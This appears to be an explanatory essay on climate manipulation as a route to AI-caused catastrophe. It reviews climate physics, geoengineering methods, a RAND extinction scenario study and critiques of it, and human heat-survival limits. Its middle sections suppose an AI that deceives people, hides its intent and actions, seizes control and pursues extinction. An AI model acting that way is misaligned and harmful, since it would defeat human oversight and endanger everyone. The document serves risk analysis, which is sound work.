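# Climate manipulation as a route to AI catastrophe, and why it is considered hard to carry out

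## How a climate could be changed on purpose, and what counts as a catastrophe

Climate manipulation is deliberate interference with the Earth's climate that is large enough to affect the whole planet. Most research on it is about limiting global warming. Much less has been done on whether an artificial intelligence (AI), or somebody using one, could do catastrophic harm by the same means.

Climate manipulation gets little attention in the debate about AI risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) covers routes that worry experts, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, but does not mention the climate. The American research organisation RAND (2024) assessed AI and severe climate change as separate hazards in a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. A 2025 RAND study considered the two together. Michael Vermeer, a scientist on that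 study, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that each of the extinction scenarios his team examined would be "immensely challenging to carry out". Changing the climate is difficult partly because the atmosphere is large and the oceans respond slowly. Somebody would also have to make and release a great deal of material, probably for years, while other people had good reason to stop them.

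### The Earth's energy balance

Sunlight brings about 340 watts to each square metre of the Earth, averaged over the globe and over day and night. Clouds, airborne particles and bright surfaces such as snow reflect about 100 of those watts back to space. The land, sea and air absorb the other 240 or so and give them off as heat radiation. In a stable climate, the Earth gives off as much energy as it absorbs.

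A radiative forcing is a change in that balance, which climate scientists measure in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases hold back some of the outgoing heat, so their forcing is positive and the planet warms. Reflective particles send sunlight away, so theirs is negative and the planet cools. A warmer planet radiates more, and so the warming continues only until the outgoing heat has caught up. To a first approximation,

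warming = forcing × response factor

where the response factor is the number of degrees by which the surface eventually warms for each extra watt per square metre. It takes in the feedbacks, meaning the further changes that warming itself sets off. When sea ice melts, for instance, it exposes darker water that absorbs more sunlight.

The standard example is a doubling of carbon dioxide. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the last full assessment by the UN's climate science panel, put the forcing from a doubling at 3.93 watts per square metre. Their best estimate of the eventual warming, known as climate sensitivity, was 3°C. Dividing the warming by the forcing gives a response factor of about 0.76°C for each watt per square metre. The chapter's very likely range for climate sensitivity is 2°C to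 5°C, which puts the factor between about 0.5 and 1.3. The chapter also concludes that feedbacks amplify warming more strongly as the planet gets hotter, so a constant factor will probably underestimate warming on the scale of ten or twenty degrees.

The same calculation applies to cooling. To cancel the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the Earth would have to reflect about 4 more of the 340 watts of sunlight that arrive per square meter on average, or a little over 1%.

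### Why the oceans delay the response

The full 3°C would take centuries to arrive, because most of the extra heat goes into the sea. Since the 1970s, the oceans have absorbed 91% of the Earth's excess energy and the atmosphere only 1%. In the textbook case, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year and doubles in 70 years, and the surface has warmed by about 1.8°C by then.

The present climate shows the same lag. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total human forcing in 2025 at 3.10 watts per square metre and the human-caused warming so far at 1.37°C. Multiplying that forcing by 0.76 gives about 2.4°C, roughly a degree more than has appeared so far. The difference corresponds to energy still flowing into the system. By the same rough arithmetic, 1.37°C of warming lets the Earth shed about 1.8 of the 3.1 watts, leaving an imbalance of about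 1.3. The measured imbalance averaged 1.04 watts over 2006–2025 and 1.12 over 2013–2025, so this crude formula matches the measurements fairly well.

The lag is an obstacle for anyone trying to overheat the planet, because much of the damage would come decades after the effort, and other people could use that time to respond. But the surface reacts to a sudden forcing within months, even though the deep ocean takes centuries to follow. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991 and threw particles into the upper atmosphere, global surface temperature fell by 0.2–0.6°C in the following year.

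### The main kinds of geoengineering

Scientists usually define geoengineering by its purpose as well as its scale. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) quotes the World Climate Research Programme's definition, which covers "deliberate large-scale manipulations of the planetary environment" that aim to counteract climate change. The physics is the same whatever the aim, so a study of risk needs to define geoengineering more broadly, as any deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth system that changes the climate. RAND calls this malicious geoengineering when the aim is to cause harm.

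Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is the most studied method of solar geoengineering, which cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight. High-altitude aircraft would spray gases into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where they would turn into reflective particles, as gases from large volcanic eruptions do. RAND's *Manipulating the Climate* (2021) lists a possible effect of 2 to 5 watts per square metre, and the upper part of that range would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Nobody has come close to trying SAI on that scale, and Poulin (2026) writes in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* that the technology is not yet available for large-scale use. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that releases material from balloons, told the US government in 2025 that it had released about a tenth of a ton in all.

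In marine cloud brightening, ships or barges spray fine droplets of seawater into low clouds over the ocean, and the salt makes the clouds reflect more light. Researchers have been testing this over Australia's Great Barrier Reef since 2016, in the hope of protecting the coral from hot water. RAND gives a range of 0.8 to 5.4 watts per square metre for its cooling effect.

Carbon removal reduces the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. Methods include planting forests, filtering carbon dioxide out of the air with machines, and fertilising the sea so that plankton take up more carbon. RAND gives time scales of about a decade to several decades for most of these methods. In principle, somebody could chill the planet by removing too much carbon, but the process is too slow and expensive to be a good weapon.

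Adding greenhouse gases would warm the climate instead. Industry has done this unintentionally for more than two centuries, mostly with carbon dioxide, which accounts for 2.37 watts per square metre of today's forcing. Some synthetic gases trap thousands of times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Industry has released tiny amounts of them by comparison, but they already contribute about 0.4 watts per square metre.

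### Four routes to harm

The most direct route is to heat the planet deliberately with those very potent gases. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that an AI could not make the Earth uninhabitable merely by speeding up ordinary warming, and that only something far stronger than carbon dioxide could do so. Such gases exist, factories can make them at industrial scale, and they stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Their persistence partly overcomes the ocean lag, because they keep trapping heat while the ocean warms. The difficulty is making enough of them and continuing production without interference.

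Solar geoengineering could also do harm by cooling the planet too much or unevenly. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a study of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) and global catastrophe, Tang and Kemp (2021) pointed to early work in game theory in which actors who do not coordinate end up cooling the planet too much. Even at the right average temperature, there can be serious damage, since changing temperature also changes rainfall, and models disagree about which regions would get wetter or drier. Among the direct environmental effects in the literature, Tang and Kemp found none that looked capable of causing a global catastrophe, particularly if the use of SAI stayed limited. But they did not rule out an unforeseen tipping point, and they noted that researchers have seldom modelled the worst cases.

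Another route is to sabotage or mismanage a solar geoengineering programme that is already running. The particles fall out of the air and someone has to keep replacing them, while greenhouse gases may go on building up. If the spraying stops abruptly, the warming it masked returns quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Tang and Kemp thought this dormant risk was the largest cause for concern about SAI. The trigger they described was a global shock, such as a nuclear war, big enough to force the spraying to stop, but sabotage or mismanagement could have the same effect. An attacker would not have to build anything or supply any of the heat. However, the attack requires a large programme that has masked a lot of warming for a long time, and no such programme exists.

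Finally, industry run by AI systems could heat the planet without anyone intending to change the climate. Factories, power stations and data centres would expand far beyond their present size under systems that give the climate no weight, and their emissions or waste heat would warm the planet. The waste heat is small at present. The Earth's energy imbalance between 1971 and 2018 came to about 25 times the primary energy that human society consumed in those years, so human energy use averaged something like 0.02 watts per square metre. It would have to grow about 170-fold from that average to match the forcing from one doubling of carbon dioxide. Emissions would matter much sooner if the new industry burned fossil fuels. Either way, the route assumes extraordinary economic growth that people can no longer restrain.

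### Who, or what, is acting

An AI might pursue one of these routes for its own ends, a person might use an AI to pursue it, or it might happen by accident. Writers on AI risk usually divide the field somewhat differently. Axios reports two broad fears, that people will weaponise AI and that they will lose control of it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also describes two pathways, one covering accidents and misuse and the other covering an AI whose goals conflict with human interests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes careless users as well as malicious ones under misuse, and adds war between great powers as a separate danger.

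For the climate, it helps to treat accidents separately from misuse because the obstacles are so different. An AI acting for itself would need control of physical industry, and would need people to cooperate or at least not to notice. A government that wanted to manipulate the climate already has factories, aircraft and staff. It might manage the whole project without an AI, so the question is what the AI would contribute. International law only partly constrains states. A 1976 treaty bans weather modification as a weapon, but RAND found no agreement that deals directly with geoengineering.

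An accident requires neither a motive nor secrecy. Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for deliberate heating with potent gases, but carelessness would be enough with a badly run solar programme or industrial heating. Accidents don't need AI either. *Geo-engineering Gone Awry*, a paper on why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, describes a hypothetical giant engineering project that opens a path into the Earth's interior, releases greenhouse gases from the crust and mantle, and sets off runaway heating.

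### Two bars of harm

People use AI "doom" to mean different things. Some mean the death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. This makes estimates of the danger hard to compare, and claims about the climate have the same problem.

Tang and Kemp define a global catastrophe as the loss of 10–25% of the world's population together with the disruption of at least one critical global system, such as food production. With more than eight billion people alive, the lower end of that range means over 800 million deaths, whereas extinction means that nobody survives.

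An example from outside the climate shows how far apart these thresholds are. Vermeer considers a disease that kills 99.99% of humanity. It would cause roughly ten times as many deaths as a global catastrophe requires, yet more than 800,000 people would still be alive, and he thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The disease would therefore cause a global catastrophe but would not by itself cause extinction.

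The same care is due when Vermeer writes that accelerated warming of the ordinary kind would fall short of an extinction threat, because people would look for new places to live, at the poles if necessary. That is a reasonable argument about whether anyone would survive. But whether the warming counted as a global catastrophe would depend on how many of the eight billion could make the move and what they would eat when they got there, which the argument doesn't address.

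## The RAND scenario study and its critics

Vermeer's article briefly summarizes *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report he wrote with two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon. The three concluded that somebody could in principle heat the planet enough to kill everyone, but they could not work out how an AI would be instrumental in doing it.

### How the authors set up the question

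The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that they began as sceptics, both about AI doom and about the people who estimate its probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such figures help anybody make policy. So they tried to disprove a hypothesis instead of estimating a probability. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected it to hold because humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet.

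A hypothesis like this is much easier to refute than to prove, because one convincing scenario would disprove it, while any number of failed scenarios would leave open the chance that the next one works. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a scenario that depends on several uncertain conditions does not refute it. Someone who started from the opposite hypothesis, that AI is an extinction threat until shown otherwise, could also keep it given the same inconclusive evidence.

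The RAND researchers examined nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, three threats that people commonly regard as existential. For each, they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, and they did not count anything short of extinction. They left aside whether an AI would try, which avoided a long dispute about machine motives.

The RAND study's threshold of human extinction excludes catastrophes that could still kill a great many people. RAND's researchers thought an AI-initiated nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but it did not meet the threshold. One reader of a later reply to RAND suggested asking how many people an AI could kill at most. Few people who accept the RAND analysis could answer with a small number.

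The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a press account that quotes the study at length, describes the three cases as wargames and simulations. They are better understood as scenario analysis, in which researchers reason through what an attacker would have to do and what would stand in the way. RAND does run exercises with players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US security officials and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The climate case had no players, so the researchers had to judge for themselves how governments would behave once they suspected that somebody was overheating the planet.

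### The geoengineering case, step by step

Vermeer does not regard ordinary warming as an extinction threat. Carbon dioxide is also a poor weapon because each doubling of its concentration adds roughly the same 4 watts per square metre, so every additional ton causes slightly less warming than the one before. With a climate sensitivity of 3°C, four doublings would give about 12°C of warming but would require sixteen times as much carbon dioxide in the air. Stronger feedbacks on a hotter planet would reduce the amount needed somewhat. Still, about two and a half centuries of industry have raised the concentration by only about half.

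This limit mostly does not apply to the most potent synthetic gases. They absorb heat at wavelengths that the air otherwise lets through, and the air contains so little of them that each extra ton still has nearly its full effect.

Vermeer puts the necessary amount at "a few hundred megatons" (a few hundred million tons) and writes that this would leave no environmental niche for humanity. He points out that people make a greater mass of plastic every year. The comparison shows that industry can produce that tonnage, but it is less helpful as a guide to the difficulty. Plastic comes from a huge number of plants that companies built over decades, openly and for paying customers, and there is nothing like that demand for these gases.

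Vermeer's article also gives no temperature for such a release and no time over which it would happen, and the claim depends on both. Whether any refuge would remain depends on how much heat the human body can tolerate as well as on the climate, and a release that took fifty years would be much easier to interrupt than one that took five.

The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities that, according to the study, an AI would need to carry this out. It would have to orchestrate chemical manufacturing on a large scale; obscure its intent, its actions and their effects; and have extinction as its objective.

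Hiding the effects looks especially hard. The gases mix through the whole atmosphere, where scientists in many countries can measure them, and nobody could keep the warming itself a secret. An AI might keep the source hidden for longer, but people would start looking for it once they knew something was wrong.

The requirement about the objective is more debatable. The RAND study argues that nobody could change the climate on this scale unintentionally, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. But hiding it would be necessary only if those observers could intervene. If AI-run industry were heating the planet unintentionally and people could no longer restrain it, it would have no need to hide. The study's conclusion that extinction requires intent therefore depends on the assumption that people are still in charge.

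The RAND researchers concluded that the scenario presents "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". The gases would be a threat even if nobody ever built an advanced AI. Since the hypothesis was about AI, the threat alone does not refute it.

To count this as a risk from AI, one has to compare two probabilities:

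risk added by AI = chance of extinction by heating with AI − chance without it

An AI could plausibly raise the first of these probabilities. It might make a vast industrial project easier to organise, or mislead people who would otherwise object. It might also attempt something no government would want, since the leaders and their families would die with everyone else. That last possibility is perhaps the best reason to think AI matters here, but it concerns motive, which the authors had set aside. They did not estimate either probability, so the size of the difference is unknown.

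### Four capabilities and three verdicts

Across all three cases, the authors concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not discover the plan in time
- the ability to survive and keep working without human maintainers

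They think an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. In Scientific American, Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems with a capacity for scheming and deception.

The requirement that the AI be able to survive without human maintainers rests mostly on the idea that killing the last people would take further action after society had collapsed. This is clearest with a pathogen, because some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them when the power supplies and data centres it ran on had probably shut down. Heating, by contrast, would need no follow-up, because gases already in the air would go on warming the planet for centuries even with every computer switched off. Survival without people is not among the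 three minimum capabilities listed for geoengineering, which seems right if the release was complete before society broke down. Otherwise, the AI would have to keep the chemical plants running by itself as the planet became too hot for their staff.

Besides climate manipulation, the RAND researchers examined nuclear weapons and pathogens. In the nuclear case, they considered the launch of all the world's warheads, more than 12,000 in nine countries. Even attacks on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The researchers thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but that isolated communities were a serious obstacle.

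| Case | Could the method kill everyone? | Main obstacle | Verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not, even with every warhead | People are too numerous and too dispersed | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Possibly | Communities that isolate themselves | Not shown to be likely, but not ruled out |
| Geoengineering | Yes, with enough very potent gas | Making the gas in such quantities and escaping notice | A true extinction threat, but AI's part is unclear |

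Nuclear weapons rank last on any reading of the table, but the order of the other two depends on whether the question is about the method itself or about AI's part in it. Geoengineering is the only method that the authors accepted without reservation could kill everyone. Pathogens have a stronger claim to be an AI risk, because the authors could describe what an AI would do at each stage, though they could not tell whether it would be enough to kill everyone.

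Popular summaries tend to leave this out. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* groups climate change with nuclear war as an unlikely route to extinction and calls pandemics the bigger threat. This fairly reflects what Vermeer wrote about ordinary warming, but it omits the potent gases, which he introduced as the bad news a few sentences later.

Judging each method separately may also make the overall danger look smaller than the authors believed it was. As The Sociable reports, they thought a capable adversary might well combine methods. A less lethal pathogen could still lead to extinction if nuclear strikes hit the places where people had survived. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, even if it was large enough to recover in good conditions. The same reasoning applies to heating that would not cause extinction by itself. It could leave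 a much smaller population with less food and fewer places to live, and something else could then kill the survivors.

### If people lose control first

A month after RAND published the study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit organisation, replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its writers approve of the attention to what an AI could do rather than what it would want. They also find the full study more nuanced than Vermeer's article, for example because the RAND researchers took seriously the risk of an AI deceiving the people who can order a nuclear strike. But they think the main conclusion is badly overconfident.

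They object partly to the choice of cases, because they see no reason why an AI far cleverer than its opponents would limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp make a related criticism of the way people usually study catastrophic risk. They argue that it is often unclear how researchers choose which hazards to include, and that researchers then treat those hazards as unconnected when they frequently have similar institutional causes.

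A commenter on the Observatory's reply argued that any AI, however clever, would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic who thinks RAND missed one ought to name it. This is reasonable, since nobody can test a claim about an unspecified method. But RAND's hypothesis covered every scenario that anyone could describe, and three cases are a small sample to support it. The dispute hardly matters for the climate, because RAND did include geoengineering, and finding a fourth method would not change how much gas it takes to overheat the planet.

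The Observatory's argument about the order of events is more relevant to the climate. In the RAND cases, an AI tries to kill people who can still notice and resist. The Observatory thinks an AI would take power first, because that requires far less killing. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, or about 0.01%, and after which the country surrendered. An AI might need less force than that if it could manipulate what people believed, or steal money and hire them. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

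This fear is common among people who work on AI. In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, Axios reported.

The Rotterdam example supports part of the argument, because it shows that a country can surrender long before an enemy has killed most of its people. However, the bombing did not force the surrender alone. German troops had already invaded and were fighting inside the country, and an AI would need something to do the work of that army. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries defeated Germany. If people lost control everywhere at once, no other country could rescue them. The example therefore makes taking control look easier than it would probably be, and it does not show how long a worldwide loss of control would last.

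Loss of control would greatly change the geoengineering case. An AI would have much less reason to hide the gases if nobody could act on what they saw, and it would not have to win people over if it already controlled the factories. The slow response of the oceans would no longer protect people either, because a delay of several decades helps only those who can use it. But somebody or something would still have to do the physical work of obtaining the raw materials, running the plants and releasing hundreds of megatons of gas.

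An AI that no longer had to deceive anybody after taking control might still have had to deceive a great many people to gain it. In that case the list of capabilities would still be roughly right, but the AI would use them in a different order and for a different immediate purpose.

The same commenter objected that this unfairly changed the question, since loss of control does not make nuclear weapons any more effective and RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might cause extinction. The Observatory replied that whoever has power over a population can do what they like with it, as genocides with simple weapons have shown. It added that an AI in control would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years to act.

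The commenter is right about the scope of the study, and control over people does not alter the physics of a bomb or a gas. But Vermeer went beyond that scope when he wrote that an AI without all four capabilities would fail. An AI that ruled openly would hardly need secrecy, and one with human servants would not need to survive without maintainers until very late in the process. Whether those capabilities are necessary depends on how the AI came to power, which the authors did not study.

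Vermeer's later paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), starts with an AI that is already outside human control. It describes the AI without mentioning persuasion or concealment, and concludes that existing technical countermeasures are unlikely to be reliable. This makes the Observatory's point about time more credible, although an AI that people cannot quickly defeat is still very different from one that rules for ever.

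Even if the Observatory is right, that does not make the climate a likely route to extinction. An AI with complete control would have many ways of killing people, and heating the planet is among the slower ones. It would also expose the AI's own machines to the heat. Loss of control therefore raises the danger from AI in general, but makes deliberate climate manipulation only one of many available means. It matters more for unintended heating by AI-run industry, where the whole problem would be that people could not stop the expansion.

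The Observatory admits that its argument is speculative and that calculation would do little to settle it. Both sides face this limit. RAND could calculate the effects of warheads and gases, but no similar calculation exists for the chance that people will lose control of an AI.

### What a scenario can establish

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible if the evidence supports every step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out a typical sequence. An AI contributes to a hazard, the hazard has real-world effects, those effects spread, and attempts to intervene fail. A catastrophe for civilisation follows, people fail to preserve or recover what they need, and eventually nobody is left. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

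The RAND climate case is strongest in the middle and at the end of this sequence. Once the gases are in the air, their effects follow from physics and chemistry, regardless of who released them. The early steps have much less support, because the study does not show how an AI would get control of a large chemical industry or why other people would fail to stop it. Its phrase about AI's unclear role accurately describes this gap.

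Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that blocking one route does not settle the overall risk, because other routes may remain open or share the same weakness. AI could therefore be dangerous even if there is good reason to dismiss geoengineering, so a good argument that AI is dangerous would not show that the danger would come from climate manipulation.

Scenarios are much worse at giving probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four capabilities had a 10% chance of arising. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be

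0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If they always arose together, it would be one in ten. The true figure would depend on how closely the capabilities are linked, and some of them surely are. An AI that is good at persuading people could use that skill to get access to factories, for instance. The RAND study does not supply the 10%, and even with that number in hand the answer could vary a thousandfold. Nor would the result be the chance of extinction, because an AI with all four capabilities could still fail.

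Historical data are of little help in estimating the missing numbers. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes, emphasises that killing everyone would take events that have been very rare or have never happened. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because they have seen many pumps fail. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked in the same way, so they remain uncertain even when they are based on a careful scenario.

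Vermeer's team chose not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, which weakens his policy argument in Scientific American. He rejects a shutdown of AI development because people care about the benefits and should not give them up to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He may be right, but how much benefit is worth giving up depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Somebody who put the chance at one in ten would have good reason to disagree with him, and the three cases would not prove that person wrong. The Observatory's objection to waiting for more evidence has a similar gap, since it gives no probability for loss of control either.

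Scenarios can still be useful without probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of advanced AI to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners work out how to respond to a crisis over Taiwan before everybody agrees on how likely one is. They look for cases that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation. Malicious geoengineering would clearly have serious consequences, but the RAND study left open whether it is plausible with an AI as the main actor. On present evidence, it would therefore be hard to justify preparations that are very expensive and useful only against that threat.

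Vermeer's recommendations mostly avoid this difficulty. Besides research on AI safety, he favours fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and restrictions on chemicals that heat the planet. Limits on the most potent gases would be worthwhile for the climate even without the AI risk, and they would make deliberate overheating harder for a government, a company or an AI. They would work only while people could still enforce them.

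## Physical limits: how much heating or cooling would threaten human survival

Vermeer did not say how hot the planet would have to be to leave humanity no refuge, but research on how heat affects the human body and models of very hot climates can be used to estimate it. Warming of about 10°C would make close to half of today's habitable land too hot for people without artificial cooling. On a rough estimate, it would take about 20°C to leave no refuge anywhere. Freezing the planet would take strong cooling that lasted far longer than any people know how to produce.

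### The humid-heat limit of the body

A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat. In hot weather most of that heat leaves as sweat evaporates, and humid air slows the evaporation. Scientists therefore measure heat stress by wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air. It shows how far evaporation can cool a wet surface.

*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) derived a survival limit from wet-bulb temperature. The body's core stays near 37°C, and the skin has to stay at about 35°C or below to carry heat away from the core. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, sweat can no longer cool the skin enough, and even a healthy person would overheat within hours. People in ordinary conditions would overheat at a lower wet-bulb temperature, because the 35°C limit assumes someone who is naked, soaked, in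 the shade, at rest and in a strong wind.

The world has less room below this limit than ordinary temperatures suggest. In the weather records for 1999–2008, the yearly peak wet-bulb temperature was most often 26–27°C and never passed 31°C. In Sherwood and Huber's climate model, these peaks rose by about 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the planet. To bring the worst places, at about 30°C, up to the limit therefore takes

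(35 − 30) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 7°C

of global warming. The same sum for a typical place, which peaks at about 26.5°C, gives 11°C. They concluded that a few small areas would become unlivable at about 7°C, and that at 11–12°C such areas would take in most of the world's population as it now lives.

Researchers have since lowered these figures. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* describes later work with fuller climate models, in which the Persian Gulf and South Asia reach 35°C at 3–4°C of global warming, though not every year. Both regions have already exceeded that temperature on rare occasions, for an hour or two at a time.

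The body also fails at lower temperatures than the theory implied. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) takes its threshold from laboratory tests on young, healthy adults who were barely exerting themselves. In humid air, once the wet-bulb temperature reached about 30.6°C, the volunteers' core temperature began to climb without levelling off. In hotter, drier air, this happened at lower wet-bulb temperatures. Crossing the threshold is not immediately fatal, but about six hours above it raises the risk of serious illness or death even for healthy people.

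This lower threshold greatly increases the estimated number of people at risk. Vecellio and colleagues combined it with climate projections and found that at 4°C above pre-industrial temperatures, about 2.7 billion people would face at least a week's worth of such daytime hours each year, and about 364 million would face three months' worth. The Yemeni port of Al Hudaydah would have about 2,400 hours a year, enough to fill the daytime of 301 days. Total exposure at 4°C would be about 190 times what the 35°C limit would give.

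Age and dry heat lower the limit further. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts it between 25.8°C and 34.1°C for young adults and between 21.9°C and 33.7°C for older ones, depending on the conditions. A 2025 laboratory study also supports a lower limit, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. Grist reports that volunteers in that study spent up to nine hours in the heat and only a few had to stop early. The researchers estimated that heatstroke would occur after about ten hours at the limit, and within 35 hours at slightly lower temperatures.

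Those hours matter because a break in the heat lets the body recover. Sherwood and Huber found little such relief during very humid spells, when the wet-bulb temperature at night typically stays within 2–3°C of the daytime peak. The exact limit remains unsettled. Filingeri and Koch Esteves (2025), in *How hot is too hot for people?*, note that no model has yet tested what people feel, how their bodies respond and what they can still do in the same group of volunteers. People also die well below any of these laboratory limits. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the 2003 European heatwave killed people at wet-bulb temperatures under 28°C.

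### Where people could still live

The new limits greatly lower estimates of how much warming would kill a large number of people. They have less effect on estimates of how much would kill everyone, because that depends on conditions in the coolest places and the best-equipped shelters.

Sherwood and Huber expected 10°C of warming to nearly halve the habitable land. Much of what remains would be at high latitudes or on high ground. In the tropics and subtropics today, most places with low peak wet-bulb temperatures are more than 650 metres above sea level. In the simulation that corresponds to about 10°C of warming, even Siberia's peak wet-bulb temperatures exceeded any in the present-day tropics. Those peaks are below the theoretical limit of 35°C but probably above the 30.6°C that Vecellio and colleagues used, so people there would need somewhere cool to shelter on the worst days.

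Air conditioning could shelter some people from such heat. Sherwood and Huber doubted that it could protect most of humanity, because billions could not afford it, it would not help outdoor workers or most livestock, and a power cut could be fatal. These are strong reasons to expect a global catastrophe but much weaker reasons to expect extinction, because a few thousand people with a reliable power supply or a deep enough cellar would be far easier to protect than eight billion.

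By a rough extrapolation, it would take about 20°C of global warming to make even the coolest refuges unsurvivable. This supposes a place on a polar coast where the yearly peak wet-bulb temperature is now 20°C and would have to rise another 15°C to reach the theoretical limit, at the same ratio of 0.75. High latitudes warm faster than average, so less global warming might be enough. With the response factor of 0.76°C per watt, 20°C corresponds to a forcing of about 26 watts per square metre, more than eight times the present human total. Stronger feedbacks on a hot planet would also reduce the forcing needed.

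Food supplies might fail long before the last cool place disappeared, and nobody has worked out how much warming that would take. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) found no comprehensive scientific assessment of whether environmental collapse could end the species. Among popular authors, Mark Lynas thinks that warming of 5–6°C or more could lead to extinction, while David Wallace-Wells expects humans to survive any foreseeable warming. Kemp criticizes academic papers for calling such temperatures catastrophic without explaining how they would cause deaths.

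He also doubts that temperature alone decides the outcome. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of breakdown but collapsed during a similar one, when it was suffering from war and inequality. By that reasoning, a global catastrophe could happen at temperatures much lower than the limits of what the body can survive, perhaps even at 2°C of warming. It would then be harder to tell how much of the harm an attacker had caused by heating the planet.

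### The moist greenhouse and the runaway greenhouse

Beyond about 20°C of warming, the atmosphere might change in ways that would leave humans no refuge. Planetary scientists distinguish two very hot states that popular writing often confuses.

In a moist greenhouse, water vapour becomes a major part of the air. At present, a very cold layer above the weather freezes out most of the vapour before it reaches the stratosphere. As the surface warms, this layer moves up into thinner air and stops trapping the vapour. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, calculated that at a surface temperature of 47°C, vapour would make up about a tenth of the air near the ground. The stratosphere would become wet, the ozone layer might break down, and the planet would slowly lose its water to space.

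That loss would take geological time, but the heat would kill people much sooner. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) also puts the threshold for this state at a surface temperature of 47°C, compared with a present average of about 16°C.

A runaway greenhouse is far more extreme. Normally, a warmer surface sends more heat to space until the warming stops. But a very wet atmosphere blocks radiation from the ground, so only its upper layers radiate to space, and their temperature hardly changes however hot the surface becomes. This limits how fast the planet can lose heat. If it absorbs heat faster than that, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface is hotter than 1,000°C.

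Goldblatt and Watson argued that greenhouse gases are unlikely to push the Earth over this limit. The gases make it harder for heat to escape, but they do not increase the energy the Earth receives and must eventually give off. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, and Goldblatt and Watson took the lowest limit to be 285. The planet would therefore have to absorb another 45 watts, for example by reflecting only 16% of sunlight instead of 30%. Removing every low cloud would add only about 25 watts.

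Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013) later narrowed the margin in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*. Using much more detailed data on how water vapour absorbs radiation, they put the limit at 282 watts. They also found that a cloudless atmosphere of steam would absorb 294 watts under today's Sun, so this state could sustain itself if something drove the Earth into it. In their model, the temperate climate disappeared once carbon dioxide reached 30,000 parts per million, about 70 times its present concentration.

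That model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air without clouds, so it left out the clouds and patches of dry air that help keep the real climate stable. The researchers judged that foreseeable emissions would not be enough to cause runaway warming. About 50 million years ago, the air held a few thousand parts per million of carbon dioxide and the Earth was about 10°C warmer than now, but no runaway warming followed.

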